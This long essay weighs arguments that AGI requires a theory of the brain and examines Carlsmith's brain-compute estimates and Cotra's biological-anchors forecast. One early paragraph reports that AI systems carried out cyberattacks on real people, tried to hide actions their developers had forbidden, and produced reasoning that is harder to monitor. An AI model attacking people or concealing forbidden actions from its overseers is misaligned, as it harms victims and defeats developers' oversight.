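Speech recognition, one of the critics' own examples, soon began improving again. Novella had used it to illustrate diminishing returns because its accuracy had nearly stopped improving by 2010. On a standard test of recorded telephone calls, a good conventional program got about 24 percent of the words wrong. Without first working out how the brain recognizes speech, Microsoft researchers cut that to about 16 percent in 2011 with a deep network and to 5.1 percent in 2017, which is about as accurate as professional transcribers.

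Myers had named protein folding as an unsolved first step toward simulating a brain from the genome. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on roughly 170,000 known structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them. Myers's forecast that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020 was still correct. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero partly answered the complaint about chess by mastering chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same learning program, although it trained a separate network for each. Current chatbots can explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance.

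In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published by Anthropic on December 3, 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the update, Claude and other AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden.

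The developers did not plan the attacks and have had to investigate them afterwards. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. For years its main goal was to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by dividing the network into parts people can understand and describing how they interact. Such work has explained particular behaviors, such as how a model plans a rhyme, but a complete account has proved difficult. During 2026 the team moved toward work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for more practical goals, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

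Researchers who study AI models can read every weight in a model, rerun it as often as they like and change any part of it, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. People built these models before they could explain them, so they can build a capable system without explaining it first.

Developers have learned which networks, data and training methods work, and a defender of Allen and Greaves could count this as some understanding of cognition. But they learned it mostly by experimenting on machines. A developer can train a hundred small models with different settings, keep the best, and use scaling laws (formulas fitted to such experiments) to estimate how a larger model will perform. The complexity brake applies to explanations, and developers have often improved their models without one.

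### What AI borrowed from neuroscience

AI owes something to the study of the brain. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview about how the two fields diverged with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google and Meta. In its introduction, The Transmitter suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute something to AI in the long term.

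The best-known debts are old:

| Finding about brains or animals | What AI researchers made of it | Its place in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts (1943) described neurons as units that fire when their combined input passes a threshold | Artificial neural networks, including Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which learned by adjusting its connections | All large models use a simplified version |
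| David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (around 1960) found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view | Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image (Kunihiko Fukushima, 1980; Yann LeCun, 1989) | Common in vision, but optional |
| Psychologists studied how animals learn from rewards | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score | Developers use it to improve language models after their first training |

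Image recognition doesn't require convolution, a design inspired by studies of the cat's brain. In 2020, Google researchers matched the best convolutional networks with a transformer that had almost no built-in knowledge of images, though it needed far more training pictures. More data could therefore replace the brain-inspired design.

Much of the rest of modern AI came from outside neuroscience. Backpropagation came from calculus, and neuroscientists still doubt that the brain uses it in that form. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. The chips that AI runs on were originally made for video games. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that digital computers can easily perform operations that biological networks cannot, and that AI on these computers advances as the hardware improves, while neuroscience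 "will continue to slowly drift forward".

Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analyzed citations between neuroscience and AI for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is growing but narrow. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, and much of what it takes in return is classical concepts. He concluded that recent advances in AI owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience in how the systems work.

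Two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argued that neuroscience has had a larger influence on AI. One said that citations miss the influence of people who moved between the fields. Demis Hassabis, who earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind, is an example. The other said that many design choices in current AI resemble supposed properties of the brain. Resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing, because engineers and evolution can reach the same solution independently. For example, computer scientists had an algorithm for reward prediction errors before anyone found that dopamine neurons follow it.

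Even if AI had borrowed heavily from neuroscience, that would not show that building AGI requires a theory of the brain. McCulloch, Pitts, Hubel and Wiesel partially described cells and small circuits, and AI researchers used their work even though none of the four could explain how the brain produces intelligence.

### Whether the last steps are different

People have built very capable AI without a theory of the brain, but this does not show that the same methods will lead to AGI. Most scientists who still want AI research to draw on the brain make roughly this argument, which is narrower than claiming that AGI requires a theory of the brain.

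In 2015, Loeb predicted that networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete, but he expected real intelligence to stay out of reach. He compared the situation to space travel. Rockets improved, but astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so travelers who hoped to explore all of it had further to go. He thought discoveries about the complexity of neurons would similarly outpace each advance in electronics.

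The comparison applies to a project to copy the brain, but not to AGI, which forecasters define by what a system can do. Discovering that a neuron is more complicated than a transistor does not make tasks such as writing a contract or proving a theorem any harder.

Duarte offers a better reason to keep studying the brain. It is the only fully general intelligence anyone knows of, and he says AI has yet to match its efficiency and flexibility. A child learns from perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), on the order of 100,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the models because children also see, touch and move. But the genome is too small to encode much of what children know, so the brain probably has a more efficient way of learning.

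Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, argued in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's reward and error signals. A language model learns at first from one simple measure, its error in predicting the next word. Marblestone thinks evolution gave the brain many such measures, suited to different regions and different stages of childhood.

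He drew on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in which older parts of the brain steer the cortex's learning. For example, these parts might contain a crude detector that triggers fear at the sight of a small scuttling shape. The cortex would learn to predict when the fear will come, and in doing so learn what a spider is. The words "there's a spider on your back" would later be enough to frighten a person, although evolution could not have built in a response to English.

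If Marblestone is right, engineers might gain a great deal from a list of these signals. The list would contain far less than a theory of how people reason, and much of it might be short enough to fit in the genome. Developers already have their own substitutes. They reward models for answers that people prefer, programs that pass tests and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. These rewards work best when answers are easy to check, so the brain's signals would be most useful for tasks where success is hard to define or takes years to judge. Nobody has yet shown that AI needs them even for those tasks.

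*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which Marblestone and Sussillo also co-wrote, called for investment in research that combines neuroscience and AI. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals would have to match the skills of real ones. An artificial squirrel, for example, would have to jump through trees. The paper argued that such research would "accelerate progress in AI", which is a weaker claim than saying that progress will stop without it. The test also goes beyond what most forecasters mean by AGI, since a machine could do the full range of intellectual work without being able to move as well as a squirrel.

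Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is impossible because nobody can adequately model the complex system that produces human intelligence. They first made this argument in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport responded in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argued that they had shown at most a practical impossibility with present mathematics, not a logical one, and had not ruled out that another kind of theory could succeed. He added that even if a perfect model of the human mind were unattainable, AGI might not need one.

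His last point is the most damaging, because trained networks are imperfect models that still perform many intellectual tasks. Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT, has a chapter titled "Why machines will not master human language". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mastering language takes intentions and a life among other people, and that a five-minute chat tests neither. But then their claim is no longer about what machines can do, which is how AGI is usually defined.

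Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument about novelty, which is that a system trained on past data will eventually fail if the world keeps changing in ways those data do not represent. But people also learn only from the past, and they cope with new situations well enough to count as generally intelligent. For this argument to hold, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify what lets people cope and show that no training process could produce it.

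The design premise is therefore false as a claim about progress in general, but the last steps to AGI may still need a theory of the brain. The case for that would be much stronger if its defenders could name an ability that AGI requires and that stops improving despite more training and new methods. The abilities that Allen and Greaves named in 2011 have since come within reach, which is a reason to doubt the next such list but does not show that every list will be wrong.

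A forecaster can assign a probability to the possibility that the last steps to AGI require a theory of the brain. Suppose that probability is 20 percent and the theory is many decades away. The overall chance of AGI then reaches 50 percent when the forecast from trends alone reaches 62.5 percent, because 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. If the probability that a theory is required is above 50 percent, trends alone cannot give a date by which AGI is more likely than not.

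## How much computing power the brain is estimated to use

A threshold forecast needs a figure for how much computing AGI requires. According to the measurement premise, nobody can supply one without knowing how the brain produces intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply one without that knowledge in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do.

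A correct estimate of the brain's computing power could still be higher than AGI needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when there is only one other bridge across the river. Counting the bricks in the old bridge might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better engineer could use. Yudkowsky expects estimates based on the brain to be too high for AGI.

### Counting signals between neurons

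The first of his four methods, and the one he trusts most, is to estimate the cost of modeling the brain's own mechanisms. For the signals that pass between neurons, the calculation is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. To estimate how often spikes reach them, Carlsmith relied mainly on the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to fire only about 0.16 times a second on average, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith used a range of 0.1 to 1, although many earlier estimates had assumed about 100. Multiplying his range by the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

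A computer can represent an arriving spike by adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith used 1 FLOP per spike for his low estimate and 100 for his high estimate, which allows for complications such as changes in the flow of ions after a spike. The resulting range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A computer simulating the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are only about 10¹¹ neurons, but it may have to check each one hundreds or thousands of times a second. If it performs one very simple operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations take about 120 FLOP per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s, which comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

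The match between the two ranges is weak confirmation because Carlsmith did not analyze the parts independently, as he explains in a note. He started from one FLOP per spike, added a margin of two orders of magnitude, and observed that the total would also cover several models of firing and learning.

### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

The second method is to find a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scale up. Moravec did this with the retina, estimating that its job takes 10⁹ calculations per second. Carlsmith scaled up that figure by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of between a thousand and a million, depending on the measure, so the estimate for the whole brain runs from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

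Moravec counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object will be. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, running such networks for a whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. That suggests 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

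The retina is one of the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue, so ignorance of what it does can explain only part of this gap. Moravec wanted a program as useful to a robot as a retina is to an animal, whereas the networks had to reproduce the output of individual cells. The networks may also be larger than necessary, since nobody has shown how small an adequate one could be.

Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. His middle estimate goes as follows:

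- The program needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, which makes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- People recognize things more reliably and in more categories, so he multiplied by 100 to get 10¹².
- He assumed that this kind of recognition takes 1 percent of the capacity of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. That is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain.
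- Dividing 10¹² by these fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ for the whole brain.

Other assumptions gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. In his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". He doubts that the fraction in the third step is meaningful, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex also responds to an animal's movements and fills in things the eye has not seen, and nobody knows how to divide its capacity among these functions.

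### Limits from energy and communication

The third method uses physics. When a computer erases a bit, it turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to reappear as heat in the surroundings. Landauer's principle gives the minimum cost:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and returns one, which erases at least eight bits, so a perfectly efficient computer with the brain's power supply could perform about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs a second. Today's multiplication circuits erase about 500 bits per operation, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹.

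These figures would strictly limit the brain only if it computed the way ordinary chips do. In theory, a machine that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs can do long calculations while erasing almost nothing. Carlsmith was more persuaded by how much energy the brain's parts use. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain gets its energy from ATP, using at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP. This argument is a useful check on the other methods because it does not depend on any theory of what the brain computes.

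The fourth method starts from how fast the brain moves information. A computer that moves data too slowly leaves its arithmetic circuits idle, so engineers tend to keep data transfer and arithmetic speeds in proportion, and evolution may have done the same. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. Nvidia's V100 chip exceeds both rates and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain does no more than that.

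The estimate depends on which resource one compares. If each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In another version of this method, AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection in a network, a task used to benchmark supercomputers. The machines it examined had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step they could take per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate starts from the same count of spikes as the first method and multiplies it by a different number, so it is not independent evidence. Carlsmith gave the fourth method little weight.

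| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modeling neurons and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹, depending on the assumptions |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less from the V100, 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from supercomputers |

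Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He warned that the experts he interviewed may have favored low estimates and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### What the estimates leave uncertain

Counting one FLOP per spike leaves out whatever else happens at a synapse. It also assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. If every synapse needs updating each millisecond, the total is 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

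Carlsmith's largest uncertainty about what determines when a neuron fires was the role of dendrites, the branches on which it receives most of its signals. Simple models add up the incoming signals, but dendrites can produce their own spikes, and two signals arriving close together can have a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. If dendrites in effect add up the signals in several groups before combining the results, modeling them takes little extra computation. In one of his examples, computing whether a neuron with 1,000 inputs fires takes 1,010 FLOP each time without such groups and 1,120 with ten of them.

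In a 2021 paper that Carlsmith had read as a preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence that dendrites might require far more computation. They trained artificial networks to predict the voltage and spikes of a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a seven-layer network, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of NMDA receptors. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, 20,000 times the top of his main range.

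Human neurons may be harder still to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks trained to imitate models of a human neuron and a rat neuron from the same layers of the cortex. At every network depth, the network imitating the human neuron was less accurate. Human neurons have larger and more complicated dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

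There are good reasons to think that 2 × 10²¹ is too high. It assumes 10¹¹ neurons, but only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. Counting only the cortical neurons lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Beniaguev's group also expected that someone could find a smaller network that works as well as theirs. The full figure would require the brain to perform about ten FLOP per molecule of ATP, a hundred times more than Christiano thought possible. Finally, Carlsmith points out that predicting a system can take more computing than the system itself could do, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work.

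Slow chemical signals matter less for this estimate than for explaining the brain. The neuropeptides that complicated research on the roundworm also carry signals in people, and a simulation without them might behave quite wrongly. But a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, which then drifts to many cells, so a computer would have few such events to calculate. Carlsmith made a similar argument about glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which use much less energy than neurons. The argument is weaker for electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. If a computer has to update them every millisecond, each could take as much computation as a thousand ordinary synapses that receive one spike a second. Carlsmith left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

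He found learning harder to bound because nobody knows what rule the cortex follows, so he estimated how much computation the candidate rules would need. The simplest rules, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Some more sophisticated methods would need vastly more, but he found nobody who thought the brain used them. He settled on at most 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps learning within the main range. This figure could be much too low if the brain uses a rule that no one has thought of.

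Other evidence suggests that the main range is too high. As with the 6502, multiplying the V100's transistor count by its clock speed gives far too high a figure, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is about 200,000 times what the chip can do. The brain may likewise use many events for each useful operation. Some local networks of thousands of neurons behave as if only about ten quantities were changing, which suggests that a program might not need to represent every cell. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones.

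A critic can fairly reply that nobody has tested whether the simple models capture the details that matter, because that requires knowing what a circuit is for, and in most of the brain researchers don't. Carlsmith noticed that experts dealt with this gap by assuming, until proven wrong, either that simple models were adequate or that every detail mattered. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ depends on the first assumption, so forecasters should treat it as an informed guess with a long tail toward higher numbers.

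### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation contains much higher figures, because they estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at various levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these among others:

| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
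| The chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants thought the level required was somewhere between the second and third rows. The estimates in those rows differ by seven orders of magnitude, and even the lower one exceeds the top of Carlsmith's main range.

The two studies estimate the computing power needed for different tasks. An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain at the chosen level of detail, including activity that may contribute nothing to the result. A program meant to match the brain's performance only has to produce equally good answers. Suppose someone takes a minute to multiply two large numbers in her head. A computer can find the product with one operation, but simulating her brain for that minute takes 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 6 × 10²⁶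 FLOP at the level of cell chemistry.

Multiplication is an extreme case because human brains did not evolve to do it. The difference is probably much smaller for recognizing a face or a predator, and Christiano expected the brain to be close to the best possible efficiency at some tasks. But for all these tasks, the computing needed to run a working simulation of the brain is only an upper limit on the computing needed to match its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figures therefore matter to a forecast only if people reach AGI by copying a brain.

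### Turning the uncertainty into years

These estimates show that the brain's computing power can be estimated without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. Carlsmith had no account of how it does so, but he still reached a range from the brain's numbers of cells and spikes and its power use. Ignorance of how the brain works does make the range wide, and how much this weakens a forecast depends on how fast computing power grows.

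The top of Carlsmith's main range is 10,000 times the bottom. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about 27 years (13.3 doublings) to grow that much. A forecaster who knew everything else still could not say in which of those 27 years computers would reach the brain's level. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, close to the recent rate for the largest AI training runs, the same growth takes about 7 years.

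| Range of FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude | Years, doubling every two years | Years, growing 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's main range) | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ (his best guess to his high figure) | 6 | 40 | 11 |
| 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ (the emulation workshop) | 7 | 47 | 13 |

The faster computing grows, the less it matters that we don't know how much computing power the brain uses. This helps a forecaster only if the fast growth lasts long enough to cross the range of estimates. The growth also depends on rising spending, so it applies to what the richest developers can run rather than to what a fixed sum will buy.

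Supercomputers passed the bottom of Carlsmith's main range in 2002 and the top in 2018. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s would take about 450,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips running at full speed, and companies are building data centers on that scale. The $2,000 graphics card that reached Moravec's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s may already be fast enough to do the brain's work. If that work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a $2,000 card won't be fast enough until about 2042, assuming computing per dollar keeps growing by 50% a year. Either card would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

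If Carlsmith's best guess is right, supercomputers have been fast enough since 2008, but the software has been missing. His figures estimate the computing needed to run an existing mind, not the computing needed to find or train one. One image-recognition network he mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

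## Forecasts that combine brain estimates with the cost of training AI

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a mind rather than run one, and to forecast from that when AGI would arrive. Her approach also covers part of the software problem that Moravec left out, because training produces the software. She circulated her model in July 2020 as a draft titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Most people who discuss her forecast treat it as a forecast of AGI.

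### How the model works

Cotra split the problem in two. She first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then projected when a developer could afford that much. For the first part she used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that suggest how much training compute is needed. The research organization Epoch AI gave these medians in a 2022 summary of her model:

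| Anchor | What Cotra assumed | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient design | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from stretches of experience lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | The model is as fast as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
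| Neural network, medium horizon | The stretches last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | The stretches last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ in 2022. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher than the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI explains that this is partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's. Another reason is that if the requirement were very low, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would already have had a good chance of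 being transformative.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each did, on average, as much computing as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors don't correspond to any process in biology. Cotra took the speed of the brain, imagined an artificial network of about that speed, and calculated the cost of training it:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

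F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimated from scaling laws and machine-learning theory. She filled in the formula as follows:

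- **Speed.** She multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by ten, giving 10¹⁶.
- **Parameters.** Networks typically performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she expected a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
- **Examples.** A model of that size would need about 10¹³, according to the description in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.
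- **Horizon.** This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

A horizon of 30,000 subjective seconds, about eight hours, gives a product of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median for medium horizons is ten times higher. She used probability distributions instead of single numbers and moved some probability away from the lowest requirements.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and the computation needed for training is directly proportional to it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word. For a model that answers customer service calls, Cotra expected the effective horizon to be much shorter than a whole call, because much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English and the right reply rarely depends on how the call will end. She thought horizons of years might still be necessary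 for some abilities, because natural selection had shaped human abilities over generations that each lasted years.

She gave the three neural network anchors 65 percent of the weight, with nearly half of that on the medium-horizon one. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10 percent each and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. The last 10 percent was for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

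To estimate when developers could afford the training, Cotra projected three trends:

- **Spending.** The cost of the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected faster growth before 2025.
- **Hardware.** The price of computing halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
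- **Algorithms.** The computing needed to train a transformative model halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

The combined model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Its median was 2052 or 2053, depending on the summary, and Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

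### Where the brain comes in

Cotra needed no theory of intelligence for this. She took the brain's speed from Carlsmith, the size of the genome from biology, and rough guesses about the number and size of nervous systems from evolutionary history. But an error in the brain's speed matters more here than in Moravec's forecast because it enters the formula twice. A model that does more computation per second also has more parameters, so it needs more training examples. If the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, a tenfold error in speed becomes a hundredfold error in the computation needed for training, and Carlsmith's main range of four orders of magnitude becomes a range of eight.

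Cotra increased 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ to allow for how much worse AI designs were in 2020 than the brain's. She drew partly on Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with natural ones. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney. Solar panels capture light a little more efficiently than leaves do, but take about 10,000 times as long to produce the energy used to make them. Nvidia's V100 chip does perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as much computing per watt as the brain. From comparisons like these, Cotra estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one.

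She settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude instead of the full 2.5. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that she also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, used about as much computing as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as impressive as the bee, which suggested almost no penalty.

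In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander shared a reader's objection that most of the comparisons with nature have little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, argued that someone making them in 2000 or 2040 would rate the algorithms of the day about equally far behind the brain.

This is a flaw because the adjustment is supposed to set the starting point for algorithmic progress in Cotra's model. She assumes that algorithms improve about 250-fold in 20 years, so a good measure of their quality should change by about 2.4 orders of magnitude over that period. A comparison of kidneys with dialysis machines would not reflect any of that change. The V100 comparison varies with time, but it measures chips, which the model already accounts for separately. Only the comparison with animals is based on what AI could do in 2020, and it is the hardest to make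 precise.

The flaw has a fairly small effect on the date. If Cotra had used the full 2.5 orders of magnitude, the model's speed would have been about 30 times higher and its training compute up to 1,000 times higher. That adds about five years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

### Whether the anchors say anything about dates

Yudkowsky rejects the anchors altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that comparing them by computation is just as bad, but people don't notice because they know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it.

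He also argues that such estimates are predictably too high. In about 2006 he saw an evolution-based estimate that producing human intelligence had taken some 10⁴³ operations. He dismissed it as far more than building AGI would require, though he had not foreseen how researchers would train modern networks. He reasoned that repeating evolution is what someone would do if they had no idea how to design a mind. Knowledge is rarely lost, so researchers were likely to find a method that needed less computation. He thinks the same applies to training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020, and that forecasters were therefore wrong to treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

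Cotra's model does include algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubts that new methods only reduce the amount of computing a task needs. He estimates that the model implies AI researchers became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers using the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computing could have matched anything AI did in 2021. He finds that hard to believe, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers.

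Yudkowsky's analogy with watts shows that an amount of some resource isn't a threshold for AGI just because the brain uses that amount. But forecasters have better evidence about computing than about watts, because scaling laws show that AI models improve predictably as training compute grows. The neural network anchors rely heavily on those laws and use the brain estimate mainly to set the size of the model. The analogy still applies to that step, because no scaling law shows that a network that performs as many operations per second as a brain will be as capable as one.

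Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one gigantic training run. He expected AI systems to prove useful at narrow tasks, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, helped by new designs. He also accepted that a shortage of suitable training data or environments could hold AI back even when computing was plentiful.

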